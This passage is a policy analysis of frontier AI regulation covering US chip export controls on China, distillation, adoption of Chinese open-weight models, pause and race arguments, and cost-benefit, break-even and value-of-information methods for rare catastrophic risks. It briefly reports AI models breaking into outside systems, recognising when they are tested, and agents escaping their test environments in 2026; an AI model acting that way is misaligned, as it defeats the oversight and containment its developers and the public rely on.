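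Washington reopened sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China partly to slow the country's push for chip independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. But Beijing urged companies to buy Chinese chips and withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong. If China protects its own chipmakers from American competition even when Washington allows sales, relaxing the controls does little to keep it dependent on American chips. But years of restrictions may have already convinced Beijing that American supply was unreliable, so the episode cannot show what China would have done without the controls.

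Both sides may be right, because the controls reduce China's computing power now but may increase its ability to make chips in the 2030s. The early reduction matters more if the most dangerous AI arrives before then, but if it arrives later, the United States may have given up its influence over Chinese supply before it most needed that influence. Present evidence favours the controls through about 2030, because Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least then.

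A longer American lead helps reduce AI risk if American developers use the time for testing or are more careful than the rivals held back, but the lead alone does not reduce it.

### Distillation

Chip controls do not stop distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation gives a developer with few chips some of the benefit of a rival's computing power. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI linked part of an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning to people associated with Moonshot. In July a White House official had said that Moonshot might have run a covert platform for large-scale distillation, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

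Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to a new architecture and denies that they came from distillation. China's government also rejects the American accusations. American companies can see who uses their models and what those users ask for, so their reports of suspicious accounts should be taken seriously. But usage records cannot show how much the copied outputs improved a Chinese model.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects better defences against copying through distillation to slow the smaller updates between major releases, and the loss of overseas computing to slow the large training runs behind new flagship models. Delays in the smaller updates would therefore suggest that distillation had mattered, though the two restrictions came so close together that their effects will be hard to separate.

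### American use of Chinese models

American companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In August 2026, 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) takes this figure from a congressional report. According to the report, the figure could understate the total use of these models because companies can also run them on their own computers. It could also overstate their share, because many companies buy directly from American developers without using OpenRouter.

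Price is a large part of the appeal of Chinese models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. Companies can also adapt open-weight models more freely. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and the maker of the programming tool Cursor built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Price and flexibility drove most of this shift, rather than safety rules, so most of it was not leakage. But it shows how easily users can move. A rule that made American models more expensive, or made them refuse more legitimate work, would push users towards models whose developers may not follow American rules. The congressional committees worried in July that companies and cyber defenders might have to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models and cheap, capable PRC-developed alternatives".

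A November report by lawmakers recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Uren finds the report vague about the security risks because its warning about problems that ordinary tests may not detect could apply to any model. He prefers its proposal to support American open-weight alternatives. That would reduce leakage by giving users another option, but American open-weight models can also lose their safeguards once downloaded.

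Political pressure can reverse some of the movement without a ban. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. However, its new owner, SpaceX, develops its own models, so it also has a commercial reason to make the change.

### Why a pause might backfire

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In an early and influential reply, *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) argued that a pause would drive research underground and to countries with looser rules, make a sudden jump in capability more likely, and weaken alignment research.

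The first objection to a pause is that careful developers are the most likely to respect it, so less careful developers would do the work that continues.

The sudden jump could happen because companies keep buying chips during a pause on large training runs. At the 4.5-fold yearly growth assumed earlier, a developer could go straight to a run about 20 times as large after a two-year pause. It would skip the intermediate model, in which it might have found new faults while they were still manageable. A government could avoid this by raising the limit in steps when the pause ends. Companies would also buy fewer chips if they expected the pause to last, although they would still need some to run existing models.

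Belrose expected a pause to cause another "winter" in alignment research, in which researchers could not test their ideas on better models and false theories became orthodoxy. This objection applies even if every country joins the pause.

Supporters of a pause replied that Belrose was criticising the wrong kind of pause. Rob Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed that a pause on large training runs should rest on a multilateral agreement, which would leave fewer places for the work to go. Others wanted a short national pause to buy time for such an agreement. In the discussion under her essay, Belrose answered that nobody could assume a temporary pause would lead to a global one, which she thought highly unlikely, and asked whether a temporary pause that failed to do so would be worse than none. Another reader said supporters should not have to prove their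 case, because advanced AI carries a risk of catastrophe and most technologies carry almost none.

### What has changed since 2023

Slowing American AI development also slows Chinese developers, because they learn from American models' outputs, from published research and from methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. The simplest version of the leakage argument leaves out this effect by assuming that Chinese developers advance at a fixed speed. On that assumption, a twelve-month American pause would turn a seven-month American lead into a five-month Chinese lead.

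Chinese developers learn from American models after release, which matters most for rules that delay releases. If American companies tested each new model for six extra months before release, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap between the best models in each country might not shrink. Limits on American computing or on the use of AI to automate research would reduce the American lead, but ChinaTalk doubts that they would eliminate it. Its conclusion does not extend to a long, complete halt, during which Chinese developers could still learn from every American model already released and might catch up to where the Americans stopped.

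The chip shortage also weakens the leakage argument, because Chinese developers have less computing power to take advantage of an American pause. The shortage makes a sudden jump more of an American problem, since most of the idle chips would be in the United States. But because of efficiency gains, a pause covering only the largest training runs would now let much of the work continue.

Alignment researchers also have far more to study than they did in 2023. During a pause now, they could learn a great deal from models that have broken into outside systems and sometimes recognise when they are being tested, though not about faults that appear only at higher levels of ability. Belrose's claim that rivals would be less careful has partly held up. Kimi K3's weak safeguards support it, but the agents that escaped their test environments in 2026 came from American developers.

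Her doubts about a global pause remain reasonable. Chinese officials are worried about AI, but the threats the state security minister described in September included political rumours and cyberattacks that used American models. He could want protection from both without wanting Chinese developers to stop.

### Governments as competitors

A government can also increase AI risk by joining the race. Suppose the United States began a crash programme to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, before China could. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind such a programme are also reasons not to start it. Its supporters assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. A rival that shared those beliefs would see an American victory as a threat to its existence,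 and might attack or sabotage the programme before it succeeded. The race would also leave less time to make the system controllable, and success would give whoever controlled it enough power to undermine democracy at home.

They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, whereas supporters of racing usually treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. The hypothetical scores below show the difference for one country. Higher scores are better.

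| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 4 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Only the rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does, but in the trust dilemma it is better only if the rival races too. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, its average score is 4*q* + (1 − *q*) for holding back and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) for racing, so holding back is better when *q* is above 50%. A crash programme could destroy the rival's confidence that the country will hold back, so the rival would race as well and both would score 2 instead of 4.

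The disagreement is therefore largely about whether winning alone is better than joint restraint. A government that fears losing control of the system, or provoking a war, has reason to prefer restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds a more immediate danger, that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

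The national-security reply is that restraint works only if the rival is restrained too. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats advanced AI, rather than the chip trade, as the real stake in the competition with China. If Beijing is going to race anyway, holding back gives the United States the worst outcome. A secure lead could also give American developers more time to be careful than they would have in a close race. A state programme might protect its models from theft better than private companies do, and could end the competition among those companies.

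Those benefits depend on the government using its lead to develop AI more cautiously. A secret programme would have fewer outside evaluators, and the officials responsible for safety might answer to the people who set the deadline. Katzke and Futerman conclude that cooperation is achievable, but neither country can trust a promise it cannot check. Keeping a programme secret to protect it from spies also prevents a rival from confirming that the programme has slowed down.

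## Weighing costs and benefits when the harm is rare and catastrophic

The same rule can prevent some accidents, displace some private safeguards and push some work abroad. Cost-benefit analysis tries to combine these effects by putting a money value on each, including any change in the chance of a disaster, and comparing the total with the baseline. This works well for road barriers, because analysts can use data from thousands of crashes a year to estimate what barriers prevent. No AI disaster has ever killed a million people, so analysts have no record from which to calculate the probability of one.

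### What US agencies have to do

Presidents have required federal agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major regulations since 1981. The current order, Executive Order 12866, dates from 1993. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews each analysis and gives agencies instructions in Circular A-4.

The 2003 version of the circular applies today. The Biden administration replaced it in 2023, but President Trump ordered its return by executive order in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The 2023 version had covered new proposals for less than a year, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. It gave more weight to future harm, to effects on poorer people and to effects outside the United States. The economist Joseph Cordes, one of its eight peer reviewers, argues in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances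 in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) that the 2003 text still needs updating.

OIRA's acting head explained the current requirements in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025). An agency must generally do a full analysis when a rule may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. Above $1 billion, it must also analyse uncertainty with formal statistical methods. The requirements now extend to independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, but they don't bind Congress or the states. They probably don't cover a letter to a single company either, such as the June order to Anthropic, because they apply to rules of general application.

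Other current requirements favour deregulation. Trump's January 2025 order tells agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and it caps the costs each agency may add. A rule that saved $10 for every dollar it cost could still break the cap. An exemption for national security regulations might cover some rules for frontier AI. In October 2025 OIRA also shortened its review of deregulation from 90 days to 28, and told agencies they need not quantify some of deregulation's benefits, such as greater private freedom. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025), written by a former OIRA analyst, argues that this amounts to ignoring the analysis when it is inconvenient.

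### The steps of an assessment

Imagine that a federal agency wants frontier developers to protect their model weights from thieves. It would go through these steps:

1. State the problem. The agency identifies a market failure and tries to measure it. A developer might underspend on security because strangers would bear most of the harm from a stolen model. Clark tells agencies not to assume that a market failure exists, or that a single rule would correct it.
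2. Set the baseline. The agency forecasts how much security developers would buy anyway. If they would all reach the required level by 2028, the rule deserves no credit for protection after that date. When Congress has ordered the rule, the agency normally compares it with a world in which Congress had not.
3. List the alternatives. These could include a basic standard, a strict one, and something quite different, such as compulsory insurance.
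4. Estimate the effects, including indirect ones. Displacement, entrenchment, chilling effects and leakage all belong here. A rule that only makes companies publish their precautions protects nobody by itself. If the agency credits the rule with the safety work that publication prompts, it must also count what that work costs.
5. Value the effects in money and discount the later ones, so that the agency can compare costs and benefits that arrive in different years.
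6. Test the sensitivity of the result by changing the uncertain numbers and seeing whether the best option changes.
7. Show who gains and who loses. Developers and their customers would pay for better security, while the protection would reach everyone, including people abroad, whose gains the 2003 circular asks agencies to report separately.

### The value of an avoided death

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) values an avoided death at $13.2 million in 2023 dollars and $14.2 million in 2025 dollars. The department updates the value for changes in prices and incomes. The examples below use $13 million.

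The figure comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to save, on average, one life. Economists infer these amounts from the extra wages in dangerous jobs, the prices of houses and safety products, and surveys.

Agencies generally use the same value of a statistical life for people of all ages. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to test its rules with double that value, $26 million, for children. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, partly because the evidence came from only four survey studies (Federal Register, 2026). The commission also feared appearing to inflate benefits to justify rules it already wanted.

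The value of a statistical life leaves out more when an analyst applies it to a catastrophe. It covers deaths but not injuries, damaged cities or the collapse of a government, and it gives no value to people who would never be born. It also treats a million deaths in one disaster as equal to a million deaths in separate accidents, although a society can recover from the accidents much more easily. And a person who would pay $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death could not pay $13 million to avoid certain death, so applying the figure to very large risks is more a convention than a measurement.

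Suppose there is a 1-in-2,000 chance each year that a stolen model causes a disaster that kills a million people. If each death is valued at $13 million, the disaster would cost $13 trillion, and the expected loss is $6.5 billion a year. A basic security standard costs $200 million a year and removes 30% of the risk, while a strict one costs $1 billion a year and removes 40%. The net benefit of each standard is the expected harm it avoids minus its cost.

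| Yearly chance of disaster without a rule | Net benefit of basic standard | Net benefit of strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $3.7bn | $4.2bn |
| 1 in 2,000 | $1.75bn | $1.6bn |
| 1 in 20,000 | −$0.005bn | −$0.74bn |

If the chance is 1 in 2,000, both standards are far better than nothing. But moving from the basic standard to the strict one costs another $800 million and prevents only $650 million more in expected harm, so the basic standard is better. If the true chance is twice as high, the strict standard is better, and if it is a tenth as high, neither is worth adopting. The choice depends mostly on this probability, which is the number the agency knows least about, and that is a reason to seek evidence on it first.

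### Break-even analysis

An agency that cannot estimate the probability of a catastrophe can use break-even analysis, which works backwards from the cost of a rule to the benefits needed to justify it. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) presents this as a way to combine known costs with benefits that cannot be given a monetary value. The Department of Homeland Security has used it for rules against terrorism, where the probability of an attack is also hard to estimate.

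The strict standard costs $1 billion a year, and the disaster would kill a million people, at a cost of $13 trillion. The standard is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly probability of the disaster by at least about 1 in 13,000 ($1 billion divided by $13 trillion). If the disaster would kill 10,000 people instead, the standard would have to lower the yearly probability by at least about 1 in 130.

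Officials then have to judge whether the reduction is believable. Even a cut as small as 1 in 13,000 is possible only if the risk without the rule is at least that large.

| Yearly chance of disaster without the rule | Share of that risk the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 77% |
| 1 in 20,000 | more than all of it |

Break-even analysis therefore still requires a judgement about the probability, but it makes that judgement easier, because people who could never agree on an exact figure may agree that the risk is above 1 in 1,000 or below 1 in 20,000.

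Analysts also have to subtract any risk the policy might add, or they will approve some rules that do harm. The strict standard in the example lowers the yearly risk by 1 in 5,000 when it works. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it backfires and raises the risk by the same amount, perhaps because every developer entrusts its weights to one approved contractor. The average reduction falls to about 1 in 8,300, which is still more than enough to break even. Once the chance of backfiring passes 31%, the rule no longer breaks even.

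Passing the test shows only that a rule is better than no rule. The strict standard passes easily at a risk of 1 in 2,000, even though the basic standard would do more good for the money.

### Discounting

Economists value a future dollar less than a present one, mainly because money invested today grows. Under the 2003 circular, agencies should show results at two discount rates. The 7% rate reflects what private investments earn before tax, and the 3% rate reflects how people trade present consumption for future consumption. The 2023 version used 2%. The table shows the present value of the $13 trillion cost of a future disaster.

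| Years until the disaster | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10.7tn | $9.7tn | $6.6tn |
| 30 | $7.2tn | $5.4tn | $1.7tn |
| 100 | $1.8tn | $0.7tn | $0.015tn |

Raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% shrinks the present value of preventing a disaster a century away by a factor of about 120. The 2003 circular lets agencies also use a lower rate when a rule has important effects on later generations. The choice of rate matters less for most AI rules, because the dangers that worry governments could arrive within a few years. The rate also cancels out in the break-even example, where each year's spending buys protection in the same year. It matters more for a policy such as funding basic safety research, which costs money now and might prevent a disaster in 2050.

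### Errors in both directions

The costs of a policy usually look more certain than its benefits. A company can ask a supplier what a security system costs, but there is no record of what a prevented disaster would have cost. In *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*, Janet McCabe, a former official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), recalls weighing health benefits against costs that were "seemingly more easily, though not always accurately, predicted" (McCabe, 2026). Estimates of what AI rules cost also vary enormously, but each at least provides a figure.

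Decision-makers can easily overlook a benefit that has no figure attached. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the illness and death it prevents by reducing smog and fine particles. It argued that its earlier figures suggested more certainty than the evidence allowed, and it still counts the reduction in pollution, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). McCabe replies that decision-makers can no longer compare costs and benefits clearly, and she expects more pollution as a result. Economists have studied the harm from air pollution since the 1980s, so if officials can set those estimates aside as too uncertain, they can do so even more easily with estimates for AI.

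The opposite error is to let the size of an imagined loss decide the outcome. Human extinction, at $13 million for each of eight billion people, would cost $104,000 trillion. A $1 billion rule would then break even if it lowered the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 104 million. No test or expert could detect a change that small, so almost any rule would pass a cost-benefit analysis. An opponent could claim just as plausibly that the rule raises the chance by the same amount, perhaps by helping a careless developer take the lead, and the rule would then fail the same analysis.

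A sensible safeguard is to accept a claimed reduction in risk only if there is a specific mechanism behind it and some evidence that it works, such as tests showing that a security standard stops skilled intruders. Claims that the rule would increase the risk should meet the same standard. It also helps to calculate the break-even point for a smaller disaster, because if a rule looks worthwhile at 10,000 deaths, the case for it does not depend on the extinction scenario.

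### Weitzman on extreme risks

The economist Martin Weitzman argued, most famously in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), that extreme outcomes can dominate the analysis even when everyone reasons carefully. The example below compares two risks that look alike for ordinary losses. A loss ten times as large is a hundred times less likely in the thin-tailed case, but only five times less likely in the fat-tailed case.

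| Loss | Thin tail: yearly chance | Thin tail: expected loss | Fat tail: yearly chance | Fat tail: expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | 1 in 100 | $100m | 1 in 100 | $100m |
| $100bn | 1 in 10,000 | $10m | 1 in 500 | $200m |
| $1tn | 1 in 1 million | $1m | 1 in 2,500 | $400m |
| $10tn | 1 in 100 million | $0.1m | 1 in 12,500 | $800m |

With a thin tail, the expected losses add up to about $111 million, nearly all of it from the smallest disaster, so an analyst could ignore the larger ones. A fat tail raises the total to $1.5 billion, and one more row, for a $100 trillion loss, would add another $1.6 billion, so the total depends on how many rows the analyst includes.

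Weitzman showed that fat tails can arise from ignorance. Scientists have few observations of extreme events, so they are unsure of both the average outcome and how widely outcomes vary. Allowing for uncertainty about the variation raises the estimated probability of extremes. He combined this with a common assumption in economics, that each lost dollar hurts more the poorer people become, without limit. The result, which he called the dismal theorem, is that society should be willing to pay an unlimited amount to reduce the risk.

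Weitzman argued that the answer may depend more on how an analyst treats the worst cases than on the discount rate or the cost of ordinary damage. He did not recommend paying an unlimited amount to avoid them. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in 2011 that Weitzman's theorem holds only under special conditions, including an extreme aversion to very low consumption. People do not spend everything they have to avoid tiny risks of disaster, such as an asteroid strike.

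Weitzman named runaway computer systems among the risks that might have fat tails. His argument is a good reason not to base an AI assessment on the most likely outcome alone. It cannot show how likely an AI catastrophe is, and it applies equally to any catastrophe that a rule might cause. An analyst should state the largest loss the assessment includes and show how the result changes if that limit is raised or lowered.

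### Sunstein on precaution

If nobody can estimate the probabilities, governments might prefer to act on the precautionary principle, which in its strong form means restricting an activity that might cause serious harm until someone proves it safe. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later ran OIRA under President Obama, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this form gives no guidance because regulation creates risks too. The principle forbids both releasing a model that might help attackers and withholding one that might help defenders, the two risks at issue in the dispute over the June order. Sunstein thinks people find the principle useful only because they focus on one vivid danger and overlook the danger on the other side.

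He keeps a narrower version for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate. A government can then choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. It should still consider cost. If a $1 billion safeguard would rule out a catastrophe and its own worst effect would be wasted money, a government following maximin would buy it.

Maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the least bad worst case, gives a clear answer only when just one of the options could lead to catastrophe. A long halt to AI development might prevent a disaster caused by AI, but it might also prevent AI from stopping a deadly pandemic. Halting and continuing then both have terrible worst cases, and the government must again ask which is more likely. Maximin also ignores any evidence about how likely each outcome is. It therefore suits a small precaution against a poorly understood danger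 much better than it suits a decision about the whole course of AI.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, examined that larger choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to run AI before shutting it off and keeping the gains.

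People should continue while another year's growth is worth more to them than the risk to their lives. In the model, this is true as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, where ten is the growth rate divided by the risk. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States today is worth about six times a year's consumption, based on the same kind of evidence as the $13 million figure. That multiple rises as people get richer, because extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure by relative risk aversion.

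| Relative risk aversion | Years of AI use | Final consumption, compared with today | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Assume that AI brings 10% growth a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. When risk aversion is 1, doubling a person's consumption is worth as much to a billionaire as to a poor person, and society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. At 2 or 3, values that economists often use, society stops using AI within five years. If the yearly risk is 2%, growth is only five times the risk, and society should never start using it.

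At these higher levels of risk aversion, Jones finds that even unlimited consumption would justify only a small risk, because consumption can improve a life only so much. Longer lives can justify a larger risk, because the gain and the potential loss are both measured in years of life. Suppose AI would halve a 1% yearly chance of dying from other causes, and people discount future years at 1%. Their remaining lives would be worth about 67 discounted years instead of 50, so they would accept any one-time risk of extinction below 25%, even if AI made them no richer. Much of the disagreement over how fast to develop AI may therefore depend on whether people expect it mainly to raise consumption or mainly to lengthen lives.

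The 10% growth and 1% risk are assumptions, not forecasts. The simple model also only allows AI development to continue or stop, while most real policies try to make AI safer as it continues. Jones considered such efforts in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He noted that the United States gave up about 4% of its yearly output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He concluded that spending at least 1% of output each year on reducing AI risk could be justified, even if we place no value on future generations. For the United States that is about $300 billion a year, far more than any rule described so far would cost. But the result assumes that the spending reduces the risk, so it supports large-scale spending on effective safety work but not an expensive rule that achieves nothing or backfires.

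### The method applied to AI regulation

The UK government commissioned an early attempt at a full assessment. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023) compared a new central AI regulator, and changes to existing regulators' rules, with a baseline of no further AI-specific regulation. The consultants modelled four effects on AI companies: bans on some products, compliance costs, changes in customers' trust, and uncertainty that might discourage investment. They also estimated the costs to the government and to other companies that build AI for their own use.

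They expected bans to reduce the value of the AI market much more than any other measure would, so they advised the government to aim bans carefully at harmful products. Extra sales could offset part of the cost if regulation made customers trust AI more, but there was little evidence on this. They also warned that their totals might be too low because they left out AI's contribution to productivity elsewhere and the possible effect on research.

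The consultants could not quantify the harm that regulation would prevent. They discussed it only in words, and their examples were discrimination and social manipulation, not mass deaths. Their figures could therefore show which option was cheaper but not which was better, and they warned readers against drawing conclusions from the numbers alone. A break-even figure for each option would partly fill this gap by showing ministers how much harm the option would have to prevent to justify its cost.

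A similar gap could in theory stop a US agency from regulating frontier models, but OIRA's review has rarely blocked a rule. Susan Dudley, who ran the office under President George W. Bush, reported in 2022 that agencies withdrew about 6% of rules during review and that OIRA sent back fewer than 1%. Many agencies write the analysis after they have settled on the rule. Courts mostly ask whether an agency gave reasons for its choices. Sunstein has suggested that they could uphold a $600 million rule to prevent a financial crisis even if the agency gave no figure for its benefits.

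Careless analysis puts a rule at greater legal risk than admitting uncertainty does. In 2023 a federal appeals court threw out a safety rule for window blinds and criticised the number of arithmetic mistakes in the analysis. Judges have also become less willing to defer to agencies since the Supreme Court overturned a long-standing doctrine of deference in 2024. The main obstacle is still political. A White House that wants a frontier AI rule can probably get it through review, and one that doesn't can block it with the ten-for-one requirement and the cost caps, whatever the benefits.

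### Scoring what a policy emphasises

American legislatures have hundreds of AI bills before them, and few will ever receive a full assessment. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) offers a faster way to compare them. The software it describes reads a policy and scores it on five subjects: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each score combines several weighted parts. For example, testing and evaluation make up 25% of the safety and security score, and whistleblower protection makes up 10%.

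The researchers interviewed 24 experts, built the scoring system from 91 policies, and checked it against 883 American government documents on AI. They publish the weights so that users can change them. This is useful because the experts found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers, and the researchers acknowledge that different weights would produce different scores.

The scores measure how strongly a policy's text matches each subject, not whether the policy would work. A bill requiring thorough testing could score well on safety even if the tests were useless or the agency had no money to enforce them. A law creating the badly guarded state archive of models described earlier could also score well on safety, even though it would make a disaster more likely. Several of the experts warned that funding and enforcement matter as much as wording, and one feared that a long list of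 scoring items would reward bills for intervening too much. The tool can help a legislator find the testing provisions in a stack of bills, but the legislator still needs an impact assessment to estimate what those provisions would do.

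## What evidence to gather first, and what waiting costs

A cost-benefit analysis often shows that a decision depends on a number nobody knows, such as the yearly chance of a disaster. Legislators can then act on a guess or wait for better evidence. Waiting has drawbacks too, and it is worthwhile only if the evidence arrives in time and could change their decision.

### Evidence that could change a decision

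Before paying for research, an analyst should write down which results would change the decision. If legislators would adopt a rule whatever a study found, the study has no value for that decision. In the earlier example, the strict security standard's benefits equal its costs if it cuts the yearly chance of disaster by about 1 in 13,000, so studies of it are useful if they could show that the real reduction is clearly above or below that figure.

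Five questions matter for almost any AI rule.

| Question | Practical source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How likely and how severe is the harm? | Incident records and expert forecasts | The records contain no catastrophes, and nobody can check the forecasts in time |
| Does the measure reduce it? | A pilot at a few companies | Volunteers may be unusually careful |
| What do companies already do? | Independent audits | Companies usually decide what auditors see |
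| Who would bear the cost? | Company accounts and public comments | Companies that expect to pay have a reason to exaggerate |
| How would companies respond? | Staggered introduction, which covers some companies before others | There are very few frontier developers to compare |

A clean record provides little evidence about the risk of rare accidents. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If every flight had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would still have been 39%.

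Expert forecasts only partly fill the gap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found that some experts thought the worst AI risks were decades away, while others expected society-wide harm within months. Forecasts this far apart can still settle a decision if they all fall on the same side of the break-even point.

A one-year pilot can test whether a rule blocks one step on the way to a disaster, even if it can't show whether the rule prevents the disaster itself. If the disaster has a 1-in-2,000 chance of happening each year, it almost certainly won't happen during the pilot, whether or not the rule works. But an agency could hire skilled intruders to try to steal model weights from companies that meet a security standard and from companies that don't. If they succeed equally often against both groups, the standard is useless however likely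 the disaster is. This is a good test to run first because it takes weeks and can rule out a bad proposal without anyone having to agree on the disaster's probability.

Staggering a rule's introduction is a better way to measure its effect on deployers, which are numerous, than on frontier developers. Suppose a rule covers three of six developers a year before the others. If those three then had the three best safety records, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20, and any less clear-cut result would be very weak evidence. The other three might also start complying early, which would hide the rule's effect.

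### What public comments contain

US regulators get much of their evidence about a proposed rule from public comments, which anyone can submit and the agency must consider. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and tested its accuracy on comments they had labelled by hand.

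A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many, and university comments cited about eight times as many research articles. Tran and colleagues found little support in comments alone for one theory of regulatory capture, that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. They suggest instead that businesses may call for evidence-based policy to delay rules.

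The citation counts are weak evidence of that motive. A company that describes its own compliance costs has nobody to cite, and officials may not be able to get that information anywhere else. The study also doesn't measure whether the cited sources were accurate or influenced the final rule.

Officials should also check who produced the evidence. More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of the 779 accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Preprints, which are papers that have not yet passed peer review, made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 39% for universities. But preprints also made up 42% of all research citations, so a regulator that accepted only peer-reviewed work would miss much of the newest evidence.

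### The value of information

Suppose a rule would last five years and is equally likely to gain the country $4 billion a year or lose it $3 billion a year. After one year, legislators will know which is true. Leaving out discounting, they have three main options:

- Adopting the rule permanently now gains $20 billion or loses $15 billion, an average gain of $2.5 billion.
- Waiting a year and then adopting the rule only if it is beneficial gains $16 billion or nothing, an average of $8 billion before the cost of the study.
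- Adopting the rule now and repealing it after a year if it proves harmful gains $20 billion or loses $3 billion, an average of $8.5 billion.

The value of information is how much gathering evidence first is expected to improve a decision. Without any evidence, legislators' best choice is to adopt the rule permanently, which is worth $2.5 billion on average. Waiting for the study's result before deciding is worth $8 billion, so they should be willing to pay up to the difference, $5.5 billion, for the study.

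Real studies are sometimes wrong. If this one gave the right answer only 80% of the time, waiting for it would be worth $5.2 billion. If it were right less than about 61% of the time, legislators would do better to adopt the rule permanently without waiting.

Adopting the rule first and repealing it if necessary beats waiting by $0.5 billion, the rule's average gain in its first year. That lead is small, so the ranking changes easily. The table compares each option with never adopting the rule.

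| Situation | Adopt permanently | Wait a year | Adopt now, repeal if harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $2.5bn | $8bn | $8.5bn |
| The rule would also prevent a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster in the first year | $12.5bn | $8bn | $18.5bn |
| A harmful rule would also create a 1% chance of that disaster in the first year | −$2.5bn | $8bn | $3.5bn |
| Repealing a harmful rule takes two extra years | $2.5bn | $8bn | $5.5bn |

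If a disaster could happen during the wait and the rule would prevent it, waiting becomes the worst of the three options, worse even than adopting a rule that nobody can repeal. Waiting becomes the best option if a harmful rule could itself cause the disaster.

Slow repeal also strengthens the case for waiting. In this example, even a four-month delay in repealing a harmful rule eliminates the advantage of acting first.

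Companies face a similar choice about when to adopt AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) treats the ability to wait as an asset, but cautions that waiting counts as a real option only if the holder has a credible right to choose later and can lose only a limited amount in the meantime. Governments can fail both tests. A government can't rely on repealing a harmful rule later if lobbyists will save it, or on acting later if legislators will have lost interest by then. Companies that only wait also build no capability of their own, and a government that delays a rule without studying the problem may know little more a year later.

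### Mistakes that are hard to undo

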